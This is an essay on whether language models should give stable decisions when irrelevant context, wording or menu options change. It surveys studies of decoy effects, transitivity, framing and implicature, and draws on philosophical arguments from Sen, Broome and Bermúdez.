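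Jev's largest shift came when the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. A shift is most defensible in this case, because the paraphrase duplicates an existing option, as the blue bus does. If a model split the wrong answer's share evenly between the two wordings and left the right answer alone, the odds of the right label over the original wrong one would double. Jev's odds rose by less than that. The right label's probability fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640, and the paraphrase took about a third of the total share for the wrong answer. Jev's largest departure from Luce's standard is therefore partly reasonable, while the small shift from an unrelated news topic is harder to justify.

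Most experiments on irrelevant alternatives use *decoys*. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard design, which Huber and colleagues devised for people in 1982. Someone chooses between two comparable products, such as a cheap one and a better one. The experimenter then adds a third product, the decoy, which is clearly inferior to one but not the other. Nobody should want the decoy, but adding it tends to make the product that beats it more popular. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found this effect in several GPT models, along with three other effects of added options.

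Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much a model's choice between two options changes when a third, worse than both, is added. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and to answer with a single letter. Then they added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other didn't change. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the small Llama 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503. In a single comparison, a score of about 0.5 means that the odds changed by about a factor of three.

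Changes of that size have little effect on a model's choices when its preference is strong. If a model favours one portfolio by 99 to 1, it will still choose it almost every time after the odds fall to 33 to 1. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' order of preference was fairly stable even though the strength of preference wasn't, so the instability showed only when the options were nearly tied.

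### Rankings and prices in language models

Models' choices have been more consistent with transitivity in experiments on gambles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gambles from earlier tests of transitivity in people. One gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on, with each offering a slightly better chance of winning slightly less money. In 60,000 choices, they found substantial evidence of intransitivity only 11 times across all the models, sets of gambles and formats.

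Buchanan and Foster's newer models did about as well. They checked cases in which a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third. In 11 of the 12 models, the remaining comparison agreed at least 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 86%, according to the table of results. (The text gives a higher figure as the lowest score, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

Both experiments, however, combined answers from both orders of the options. This is sensible because many models favour whichever option comes first. When Buchanan and Foster offered a choice between two identical portfolios, nine of their 12 models picked the same label more than 95% of the time. But combining the orders also removes an effect of irrelevant context before anyone tests the ranking.

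In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two short stories about wrongdoing was worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. The stories came in six levels of severity. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and kept the results for each order separate, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

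They checked in three ways whether each set fitted a ranking of the seven principles. The mildest test requires the model to choose the higher-ranked option at least half the time, and 60% of the sets passed. A stricter test requires at least 90% agreement with the ranking on every pair, and 13% passed. A third test, which 22% passed, allows the model to draw a different ranking at random each time, provided every ranking is transitive. For example, if such a model judges A worse than B in 80% of runs and B worse than C in 80%, it must judge A worse than C in at least 60%.

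A pass rate of 60% on the mildest test is far above chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and one pair in the wrong direction can be enough to fail. If a coin decided the direction of each pair, only about one set of choices in 416 would form a ranking. The models' choices had a lot of structure, but much of it depended on the order of presentation. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one.

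At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations when the stories came in one order and as the second least bad when they came in the other. Both rankings were transitive, so an evaluator who tested only for transitivity would have passed the model both times.

Averaging hid the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same tidy moral ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. (All five models answered without reasoning first, and might have done better with it.)

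Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, come closer to testing invariance because they asked about the same preferences in two ways. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of what a traveller or tenant wanted. In one question, they asked for the most this person would pay for a certain flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they gave two offers with their prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

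The answers should agree. Suppose the person would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $450 for another that costs $320. She gains $100 from the first and $130 from the second, so the second flight's price could rise by $30 before she stopped preferring it. The researchers asked each model each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the averages, so sampling variation alone probably doesn't explain most of the gaps.

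| Model | Comparisons with a detectable gap | Comparisons where the preferred offer reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2.1% |

There were only 48 comparisons per model, so a reversal rate of 12.5% means six cases. The first column also doesn't reliably show which model is most consistent. Qwen had the fewest detectable gaps, but for hotels its answers departed furthest from any single set of values, by 45% of the typical price. Its repeated answers probably varied more, which would make real gaps harder to detect.

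Ford and colleagues' test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much she has already spent. Someone on a tight budget could reasonably violate that assumption, so a gap in dollars isn't necessarily a failure of invariance. A reversal in which offer comes out ahead is harder to excuse, because an agent that bought the leading offer would buy a different flight depending on which question its programmer happened to use. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent about prices, so the results can't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

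### The money pump

The traditional reason for calling incoherence a fault is that someone can exploit it. In the usual *money pump*, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap until she is back where she began with less money. The same trick works with only two options on a decision-maker whose preferences change with how the options are described.

Suppose a model buys supplies for a company and holds contract B. It prefers contract A when it reads that 95% of A's deliveries are on time, and B when it reads that 5% of them are late. A trader offers to exchange one contract for the other for a fee of 1 per exchange.

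| Step | Description of contract A | Contract held afterwards | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None yet | B | 0 |
| First swap | "On time 95% of the time" | A | 1 |
| Second swap | "Late 5% of the time" | B | 2 |

The company ends with the contract it had, minus 2, and the trader can start again.

This money pump works only if the trader controls the description and the model can trade repeatedly, doesn't detect that it has returned to an earlier position, and prefers each new option strongly enough to pay for it. A flip between two nearly equal options doesn't show a preference that strong. Deployed models meet some of these conditions. Sellers and customers often write part of the context, and a model that starts each request with an empty context has no record of the last trade unless the surrounding software supplies one. Repeated trading is rarer. A purchasing agent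 might do it, but a bank's model can't keep paying to swap one applicant's rejection for an approval and back. Buchanan and Foster mention the money pump as a reason to care about transitivity, but they asked for single choices in separate sessions, with no fee for changing.

A trader who can repeat an offer at no cost can also exploit ordinary randomness. Suppose a model agrees to pay for the swap from B to A in 10% of runs, and for the swap back in 10% of runs, however the contracts are described. Its choice rates are stable, but the trader still needs only about ten attempts on average to complete each swap. The company could protect itself against both kinds of exploitation by keeping a log of past trades and refusing to pay to reverse them. The money pump is therefore a good reason to put safeguards on models that trade, but a weaker reason to demand stability from models in general.

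### Which differences count

Judging a model by the pattern of its choices alone faces a deeper objection. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused" and argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell one of his examples. A fruit tray reaches a guest at a party with several pears and a single apple on it, and he takes a pear. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple. This looks like a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an extra apple has reversed his choice between an apple and a pear. But the guest is only being polite. He likes apples best, and he won't take the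 last one. Someone who knew only which fruit he took from which tray could not tell his good manners from confusion. (In other examples, the menu changes the choice because it carries information about the options.)

A defender of the axioms can reply that the options have been misdescribed. Taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains are different options. The guest prefers the second to a pear and a pear to the first, which is consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general framework for redescribing options in this way and show that it can restore consistency. But they think Sen's point still holds, because one must know about the guest's manners before redescribing his options.

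The philosopher John Broome develops this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can answer that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, because only the second is cowardly. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them are not circular.

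Anyone can use Maurice's defence. If every difference makes two outcomes distinct, no preferences can be intransitive, and the axiom forbids nothing. Broome avoids this by treating outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but we have to judge whether it is worth caring about before we can apply the axiom.

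Invariance depends on the same kind of judgement. A model might approve a loan when the application mentions one religion and reject it when the application mentions another. Someone could defend the model by saying that lending to members of different religions produces different outcomes, and that the model prefers one to the other. No axiom rules that out. The reply has to be that religion is not a reason for or against lending, which is the starting point of the argument from reasons. So coherence alone cannot determine what is irrelevant, and the argument from the axioms depends on the argument from reasons.

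The axioms are still useful, because applying them requires a judgement that is often much easier than the decision itself. People who disagree about whether disloyalty is worse than unfairness can agree that the answer shouldn't depend on which story came first. With that agreed, an evaluator can find a fault in Grok's rankings without knowing the right ranking. When a model is deployed, the aims that Sen asks for may even be written in the deployer's instructions.

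Wasson and colleagues had to make a judgement of this kind about their own results, because the models' rankings changed with both the severity and the order of the stories. They left experts in ethics to decide whether the changes with severity were acceptable, but treated the changes with order as more clearly a fault. Transitivity doesn't justify that distinction, which depends instead on the fact that the severity of a wrong, unlike its position in a question, can be a reason to judge it worse.

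## When seemingly irrelevant words carry information

In the loan example, the sentence about green made no difference because green is equally popular among applicants who default and applicants who repay. But the lender also learns that someone chose to include that sentence in a loan application, and this choice may be evidence about repayment even if the colour is not. Perhaps applicants with little income are more likely to mention their favourite colour.

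The philosopher Paul Grice saw conversation as cooperative. Speakers generally follow certain maxims, such as being relevant, and listeners rely on them to do so. If Anna asks whether Ben is coming to dinner and hears that his daughter has a fever, she concludes that he probably isn't, although nobody has said so. Grice called this kind of conclusion an *implicature*. Ignoring the fever because it isn't about dinner would not make Anna more rational.

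People rarely mention things for no reason, so a good listener wonders what the reason was. This makes the argument for stability harder to apply. An experimenter adds a sentence, calls it irrelevant and counts every changed decision as a fault. But if a sensible listener would have learned something from the sentence, the change may only show that the model used that information.

Menus can be informative too. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagine a man in an unfamiliar restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or steak. He would order steak in a good restaurant, but he doesn't trust this one, so he asks for salmon. The waiter then returns and says the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak. His choice violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is sensible because a kitchen that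 serves frogs' legs can probably cook steak well.

### What a choice of words reveals

In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie apply this reasoning to rewording. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent. But a speaker's choice between them depends on what she knows and thinks about the cup, so her wording conveys information that neither sentence states.

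In one of their experiments, people rolled a die six times and then described the result. The die had either five black sides and one white, or one black and five white. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so the rarer colour often came up more than expected. When a die landed three times on each colour, 83% of people reported how many times black came up if black was the rarer colour on their die, compared with 36% if it was the more common colour.

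A listener who can't see the die can use this to infer which colour is rarer. Suppose she thinks black is equally likely to be the rarer or the more common colour. "Black three times out of six" and "white three times out of six" are true of the same rolls, but hearing the first raises the chance that black is rarer to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%, while hearing the second lowers it to 21%.

Listeners do pick up such clues. In another experiment, people poured water from a full glass into an empty one, and the experimenter then asked them to put either a "half-empty" or a "half-full" cup on a marked square. They chose the glass that had started full more often when he asked for a "half-empty" one. *On glasses half full or half empty* attributes this clue about the starting point to an implicature about background conditions. Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In one study, people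 read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one with the same record, and those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report the success rate rather than the failure rate.

So a patient who hears that a treatment has a "20% mortality rate", rather than an "80% survival rate", has some reason to suspect that it kills more people than similar treatments do. Sher and McKenzie conclude that rationality requires the same response to descriptions that are *information-equivalent*, not merely logically equivalent. Information-equivalent descriptions support the same inferences about anything that matters to the choice, including inferences from the speaker's wording. Logically equivalent statements have the same implications, but a listener also learns which one the speaker chose, and "somebody called the cup half empty" is not equivalent to "somebody called the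 cup half full".

The other coherence norms need the same qualification. Independence of irrelevant alternatives assumes that a decision-maker knows the same things whichever menu she sees, but what the man in the restaurant knew depended on the menu.

*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these inferences alone can produce a framing effect. Students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. Some read that a player "made 40%" of his shots and others that he "missed 60%". They rated his value to the team from 0 to 10, and the averages were 4.93 and 3.42, respectively.

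A separate group read the same sentences but guessed how a typical player performs instead of rating the player. Those who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. The researchers then gave each guess to a new student as background information, along with the same description of the player, that he makes 40% of his shots and misses 60%. Students given a guess from the "made" group rated him 5.50 on average, and those given a guess from the "missed" group rated him 4.46. The inference about a typical player was enough to produce a gap of 1.04 points, about two-thirds of the original 1.51, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

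If inference causes the effect, people who already know what is typical should show less of it. In a second experiment, about NBA free throws, the estimated gap was 2.27 points among people who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz and 0.56 among those who got every question right. Basketball knowledge did not affect how the same people responded to "survive" and "die" in a medical question.

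Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on framing and present framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

### A listener with nothing but text

A bank clerk can see a customer, hear her hesitate and consult a colleague, but a language model often has only text from which to infer who is asking, what she already knows and why she wants the answer. If a user asks about the dose of a drug and mentions that she has just finished a night shift on the ward, she is probably a nurse, and a more technical answer would suit her. The night shift doesn't affect the correct dose, but a model that ignored it would be worse at its job.

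Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, observed a model filling in an unstated situation in this way. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that it was a customer in a grocery store and gave it prices for 40 products, ranging from zero to twice the usual price. They then asked about details they had left out. At higher prices, the model estimated that it had paid more last time, that a competing product cost more, and that the product had longer until it expired. These guesses are reasonable, since an expensive soda suggests an expensive shop and very cheap chicken may be close to expiring.

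However, the researchers had set the prices themselves and wanted to know how price alone affects sales. When they asked whether the customer would buy, the model's purchases rose with the price at first and only then fell, even if one leaves out the price of zero. Among about 1,000 people who answered a similar survey, purchases fell as prices rose. (Each person saw 40 products in a row, with prices that jumped around, so people may have had less reason to read anything into a price.)

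Gui and Toubia attribute part of the problem to ambiguity in the question. "Would she buy it at $8?" can mean "Would she buy it in a shop where it happens to cost $8?" or "Would she buy it if someone changed the price to $8 and left everything else alone?" These questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly when they are worded identically. If an evaluator meant the second question and the model answered the first, the evaluator has not found a fault in the model.

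### How far the excuse reaches

The objection doesn't refute stability, which applies only when the added text gives no reason to change the decision. If the night shift is evidence that the user is a nurse, it is relevant. But the objection does show that nobody can tell from the words alone whether a sentence is irrelevant. For example, an applicant's choice to mention her religion in a letter may reveal something, but if a form requires her to state it, its presence reveals nothing.

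Still, an inference can justify only a change of the right size and in the right direction. Suppose a patient has a 0.30 probability of being ill, and the doctor who refers her mentions in his letter that she likes gardening. Gardening has nothing to do with the illness. But perhaps doctors write longer letters about patients who worry them, and so mention hobbies in 30% of letters about ill patients and 20% of letters about healthy ones. The mention is then 1.5 times as likely if she is ill. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, and it multiplies the odds:

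odds after the mention = odds before it × P(mention | ill) / P(mention | healthy)

The odds of illness rise from 0.43 (0.30/0.70) to 0.64, a probability of 0.39. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients like her, 300 are ill and 700 are healthy. The doctors mention a hobby for 90 of the ill patients and 140 of the healthy ones, so 90 of the 230 patients whose letters mention a hobby, or 39%, are ill.

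Suppose a model raises its estimate to 0.90 after reading about the garden. The odds are then 9 to 1, which is 21 times the original odds. The increase would be justified only if doctors mentioned gardening in, say, 63% of letters about ill patients and 3% of letters about healthy ones, and it is hard to imagine why they would. Lowering the estimate to 0.20 would also be wrong, because on these figures the mention of gardening is evidence of illness.

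This test is much harder to apply to decisions than to probabilities, because weak evidence can justify reversing a decision when the options are nearly tied. In the earlier example, treatment was worthwhile above a probability of 0.20. If the patient's probability had started at 0.15, the mention of gardening would have raised it to 0.21, and the doctor should have switched to treating her.

This matters for the disease problem, in which both programmes save 200 of 600 people on average. Sher and McKenzie had people read full descriptions of the two programmes, state which they preferred and then describe them to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it by the number of people it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener who starts with no idea of the speaker's preference should therefore put a 63% chance on the certain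 programme after hearing "saved" and a 27% chance after hearing "die". If she has no other way to choose, she could reasonably follow the hint every time, and her choices would then change completely with the wording. (Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary and say they do not know how much leaked information matters in such problems. Most people also described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, which the standard problem does not do.)

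So a large gap between wordings doesn't by itself show that a model overreacted. It is better to check whether the gap shrinks when the model has other information to use, as it did for people who knew about basketball. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models on four problems of this type, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each worded once as gains and once as losses. Before choosing, a model could read up to four cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the certain option with the loss wording than with the gain wording.

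| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity to wording is the hardest to justify. Most of the information on the cards counted against the gamble, so with the cards available, any hint in the wording about the speaker's preference should have mattered less. But with up to four cards, the model chose the certain option in every run under gain wording and in only 34% of runs under loss wording.

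The smaller gaps in other models don't prove that they were drawing sensible inferences, though. The cards pushed towards the certain option under both wordings, which would narrow the gap even in a model that was merely distracted, and the format of the prompt changed when the researchers introduced the cards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, where the two wordings may not be quite equivalent, because "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. (All six models date from 2025 or earlier and answered without reasoning first. Ge and colleagues had found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of wording.)

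The excuse also fails when words reveal something about the speaker but nothing more about the case. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 American adults read a report of a study in which girls and boys did equally well at maths. One version stated that girls do as well as boys, which hints that boys set the standard, and the other reversed the two. The readers then had to choose which sex was naturally better at maths. Among the 29% who didn't later cite the comparison as an influence on their judgement, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among the rest, 51% and 29% did.

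In a separate test of how well people detect such hints, those who had chosen the sex that the wording favoured scored higher. Their skill at detecting hints apparently led them away from the evidence in the report. They could not answer "neither", but they could report low confidence in their choice. A further experiment suggests that people can also notice a hint and reject it. It used groups with no reputation for being good or bad at maths, and readers who cited the comparisons were no less swayed than the others. Those who cited them in the first experiment had therefore probably discounted a stereotype that they recognised.

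A model that has the facts should likewise be able to discount a hint. *FramingQA* (2026) tests this with questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics that each name either the correct answer or a wrong one. Someone who asks "Is it pneumonia?" probably suspects pneumonia, and if she has examined the patient, her suspicion is evidence. But the benchmark keeps the factual evidence fixed, and models still gave inconsistent answers depending on which option the question named.

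Maths problems are an even clearer case. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), adding the sentence "Max has 1000 more books than Mary" to a problem caused Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, to make a mistake. Such sentences do more harm when they are on the same topic as the problem. This fits the idea that models treat information as relevant because it is mentioned, since the numbers in a school maths problem are usually needed to solve it. That explains the mistake but doesn't excuse it, because the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer.

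A decision-maker sometimes should not use an inference even if it is accurate. If applicants who mention a particular religion did default slightly more often, a bank that raised its estimate of their default risk would be making an accurate inference, but the applicants could still complain of unfair treatment.

### Separating inference from distraction

The most direct way to test whether a model is drawing an inference from someone's choice to include a sentence is to tell it that a computer inserted the sentence at random. Any effect that came from that inference should then disappear, although if the sentence reports a true fact about the applicant, the fact itself may still matter. But the warning might also help a distracted model by marking the sentence as one to ignore. If the effect persists, the model may have failed to take the warning into account.

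Gui and Toubia did something similar when they told models that the price in their survey was random. Average errors in predicting what people would buy fell by between 1% and over 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, so most of the error remained. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert on customers, which may explain some of the improvement.

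*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) tested a vaguer warning, which told models to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" in maths problems. A model that still makes mistakes after this warning may be failing to identify the extra sentence rather than failing to follow the instruction.

Experimenters can also add meaningless text, such as a string of random letters. Such text makes no claim about the case, so if it changes a decision, distraction is the more likely explanation. The model could still infer something from its presence, for example that the file is damaged or that someone is running a test. Even if random letters have no effect, the model may still be distracted by the meaning of other irrelevant text, such as a story about a foul smell.

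The remaining approach is to check whether the change in the decision agrees with the information. Leong and colleagues' design for students would work on models. In one run, the model would read the sentence and report what it suggests. In a fresh run, the model would receive that estimate in neutral wording, and the experimenter would compare the resulting change with the one the original sentence caused. A much larger change from the original sentence would point to distraction. A match would be weaker evidence of inference, because the unpleasant associations of "missed" could lower both the estimate and the rating without any reasoning about why a speaker chose the word.

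*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) covers 400 phrases that try to influence a model without changing its task, grouped into 13 strategies. The strategies ranked in much the same order of effectiveness across model families and sizes. This agreement doesn't show whether the models learned the same conventions of human conversation or share a weakness, because either would produce it.

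A match also doesn't show that the inference was correct. To check that, someone has to know how often people choose those words in each situation, as Sher and McKenzie found out for dice. Nobody knows this for most sentences. For example, no bank has published how often applicants who later default mention that they like green. An evaluator therefore has to judge what likelihood ratio is plausible.

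## When values conflict or reasons run out

Wording can change a decision even when it tells the decision-maker nothing new. Suppose a property company asks a model whether to evict a tenant who is four months behind on rent. One version of the request calls eviction "enforcing the lease", and another calls it "putting a family on the street". Both versions include all the facts about the tenant, the debt and the law, so neither phrase adds information, but each accurately describes something that matters. If the model recommends eviction for the first version but not the second, it violates invariance. This is less clearly a mistake than if a remark about the weather had caused the reversal.

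One defence of such reversals is that a description can give a reason by drawing attention to a feature that is less noticeable under another description. A more modest defence is that reasons sometimes don't settle what to do, and letting something irrelevant settle it does no harm in those cases.

### Agamemnon's daughter

Bermúdez (2020), in *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, a chapter of his book *Frame It Again*, argues that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under two descriptions. His main example is Agamemnon, the king who leads the Greek fleet against Troy. When the wind drops, a prophet tells him that the ships will sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. As Bermúdez describes him, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter.

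Let *o* be the outcome in which Iphigenia dies, let F₁(*o*) and F₂(*o*) be that outcome under the two descriptions, and let B be failing the ships and people. Writing *x* ≻ *y* for "he prefers *x* to *y*", his preferences are

F₁(*o*) ≻ B ≻ F₂(*o*)

Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. With truly cyclical preferences, such as those behind the usual money pump, there is always something else a person would rather have. Agamemnon's chain of preferences has a best and a worst option, and it becomes a cycle only if he has to value F₁(*o*) and F₂(*o*) alike. Bermúdez denies that he has to, even though Agamemnon knows they are the same death.

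The argument that this can be rational goes roughly as follows.

1. Rational preferences rest on reasons.
2. Which reasons a person can see depends partly on how she frames the outcome. When Agamemnon thinks of Artemis's will, the fate of the fleet stands out and his duty as a father recedes, and when he thinks of murder it is the other way round.
3. In some decisions the values pull in different directions, and no larger frame brings them all under a single measure.
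4. Someone who wants to do justice to such a decision must therefore look at it through more than one frame, and may end up with the preferences that each frame supports.

On this view, quasi-cyclical preferences can come from careful deliberation, and they are as rational as the deliberation that produced them.

Bermúdez goes further and says that rationality sometimes requires this sensitivity to frames. According to Ivanković's (2022) review of the book, Bermúdez claims that an Agamemnon who saw only one frame would be more consistent but "missing something very important". Bermúdez also discusses George Orwell, who saw the enemy soldiers in the Spanish Civil War as fascists until one fled half-dressed and Orwell saw him as a fellow human being. Whether or not Orwell fired, he could keep both frames, and the one he didn't act on would leave him with mixed feelings about what he had done.

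However, the argument covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. Ivanković explains that Bermúdez agrees people are irrational if they learn that the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same programmes and still don't adjust their preferences. Bermúdez defends only people like Agamemnon, who know from the start that the descriptions refer to the same outcome and have a reason for valuing it differently under each.

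*Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, by Sher and McKenzie, draws a distinction that limits the defence of a model whose decision changes with the wording. A *descriptive frame* is the wording given to the decision-maker, and a *conceptual frame* is the decision-maker's own way of representing the options, values and reasons. Invariance is about descriptive frames. Agamemnon's difficulty is about conceptual ones, because nobody reworded his choice and he would have had the same two thoughts about it whatever phrase the prophet used.

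A model that reads "enforcing the lease" and never considers where the family will live is like the Agamemnon who sees only one frame. If it considered both sides of the eviction whichever phrase the request contained, it would have the same considerations before it both times, and the phrase would have much less to change. So a model that met Bermúdez's standard of good reasoning would probably be more stable under rewording than one that did not. (Sher and McKenzie allow that wording may sometimes work by making one conceptual frame more prominent, so that an effect of wording could be a sign of the flexibility that Bermúdez admires. An evaluator could look for that flexibility by checking whether the model's reasoning mentions the other side at all.)

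### Can one description hold everything that matters?

Bermúdez restated his case in a 2022 journal article, which was published with 27 commentaries. Several commentators object that Agamemnon doesn't have the preferences Bermúdez attributes to him.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, compares him to someone who prefers coffee to tea. That person isn't inconsistent if she orders tea because the coffee is watery and overpriced, because what she meant was that she prefers coffee other things being equal. Agamemnon likewise prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, other things being equal. In this case other things are not equal, and once he has taken everything into account he has one preference about whether she should die, however anyone describes her death. (Lau thinks the sacrifice is the rational choice, but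 the reply would work just as well if it were not.)

Lau responds similarly to Bermúdez's less violent examples. In one, two people are stuck in a car in a snowdrift, and each can dig or stay in the warm car. If the driver thinks only of himself, he would most like the other person to dig alone, and his second choice is for both to dig. If he thinks of the two of them as a team, he most wants both to dig. Bermúdez suggests that concern for fairness can lead the driver from the first ranking to the second, and that he can rationally keep both. Lau answers that if fairness matters to the driver, his first ranking left it out, and he should correct that ranking rather than keep it alongside the second.

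Sometimes the frame changes the outcome. A student who believes intelligence can grow may do better on a course than one who believes it is fixed, so it could be rational to take the course only with the first outlook. But Lau points out that the student is choosing between two packages, each made up of the course and an outlook. Because the packages lead to different results, invariance doesn't require her to value them equally.

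*Quasi-cyclical preferences in the ethics of Plato, Aristotle, and Kant* (2022) supports Bermúdez. It argues that in these ethical traditions, the principle someone acts on or the character trait she shows can rationally affect how she values an outcome. For example, a shopkeeper may value giving correct change out of honesty more than giving it out of fear for his reputation. A defender of invariance can reply, as before, that these are two different acts, much as taking the last apple differs from taking one of several.

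Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, argues against the idea that people have preferences over outcomes under a description. The people in Bermúdez's examples know that both descriptions fit the same outcome, "neutrally understood". If Agamemnon can recognise that, he can think about the outcome apart from either frame, and Bermúdez has no good reason to restrict Agamemnon's preferences to framed outcomes.

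Paul Weirich's commentary, *The received view of framing* (2022), distinguishes preferences someone holds all things considered from those she holds while putting some considerations aside. Agamemnon's two preferences look like the second kind, since each leaves out what the other is about. Weirich also allows for people who have no complete ranking of their options, all things considered. A frame could then affect such a person's choice without changing any preference she holds all things considered.

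Ivanković's related worry is that Agamemnon's preferences may be only "quasi-preferences", considerations on each side of a decision he has not yet made. If they did move him to act, and he could reverse his actions, he might keep acting and then reversing himself, like the victim of a money pump.

Bermúdez answered the commentaries in *Frames and rationality* (2022), but his main defence against the charge of inconsistency was already part of his theory. He holds that people can think about an outcome only by seeing or describing it in some way, so every preference is about framed outcomes, including the supposedly neutral ones.

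He may well be right that every thought about an outcome uses some description, but that doesn't show that each description has to leave out what the other includes. "Killing my daughter because Artemis demands it, so that the fleet can sail" is also a description, and Agamemnon can understand it. So the dispute depends on step 3, the claim that no larger frame can bring the values together. The long description lets Agamemnon consider both values at once, but it doesn't specify how much weight each deserves.

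If Agamemnon can weigh the conflicting values, Lau is right and he has a single preference that doesn't depend on the wording. If he can't, it seems more natural to conclude that he has no overall preference between the two courses than that he has two opposite ones. His mixed feelings don't prove otherwise, because anyone who gives up something of great value may regret it, even after making the right choice. Neither case requires preferences that change with the description. All that remains of Bermúdez's argument is that a person's values may leave a choice open, which doesn't depend on anything special about frames.

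### Picking

In a puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands midway between two identical piles of hay. It has no reason to choose one over the other, so it eats neither and starves. The donkey is making a mistake, because it has an excellent reason to eat, and lacking a preference between the piles doesn't justify refusing both.

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser reserve the word *choosing* for decisions based on reasons. Someone who is strictly indifferent between the options *picks*, like a shopper taking one of several identical cans of soup. People may have to pick even when the stakes are high, for example when a great deal depends on which of two doors someone opens and she has no clue what lies behind either. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also think it rational to pick a hotel without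 comparing them all, because the comparison would take more effort than it is worth.

Something still has to determine which of the cans the shopper takes, perhaps where her hand was or which label caught her eye. These facts cause her to take one can but give her no reason to prefer it, and she has done nothing wrong.

If a company asks a model to order from one of two identical suppliers, and the model always picks the one listed first, its decision depends on irrelevant context. The decision is unstable by the definition, because reversing the list changes which supplier gets the order. But the argument from reasons shows a mistake only when the reasons favour one option. Here they favour neither, and the company gets the same goods at the same price either way.

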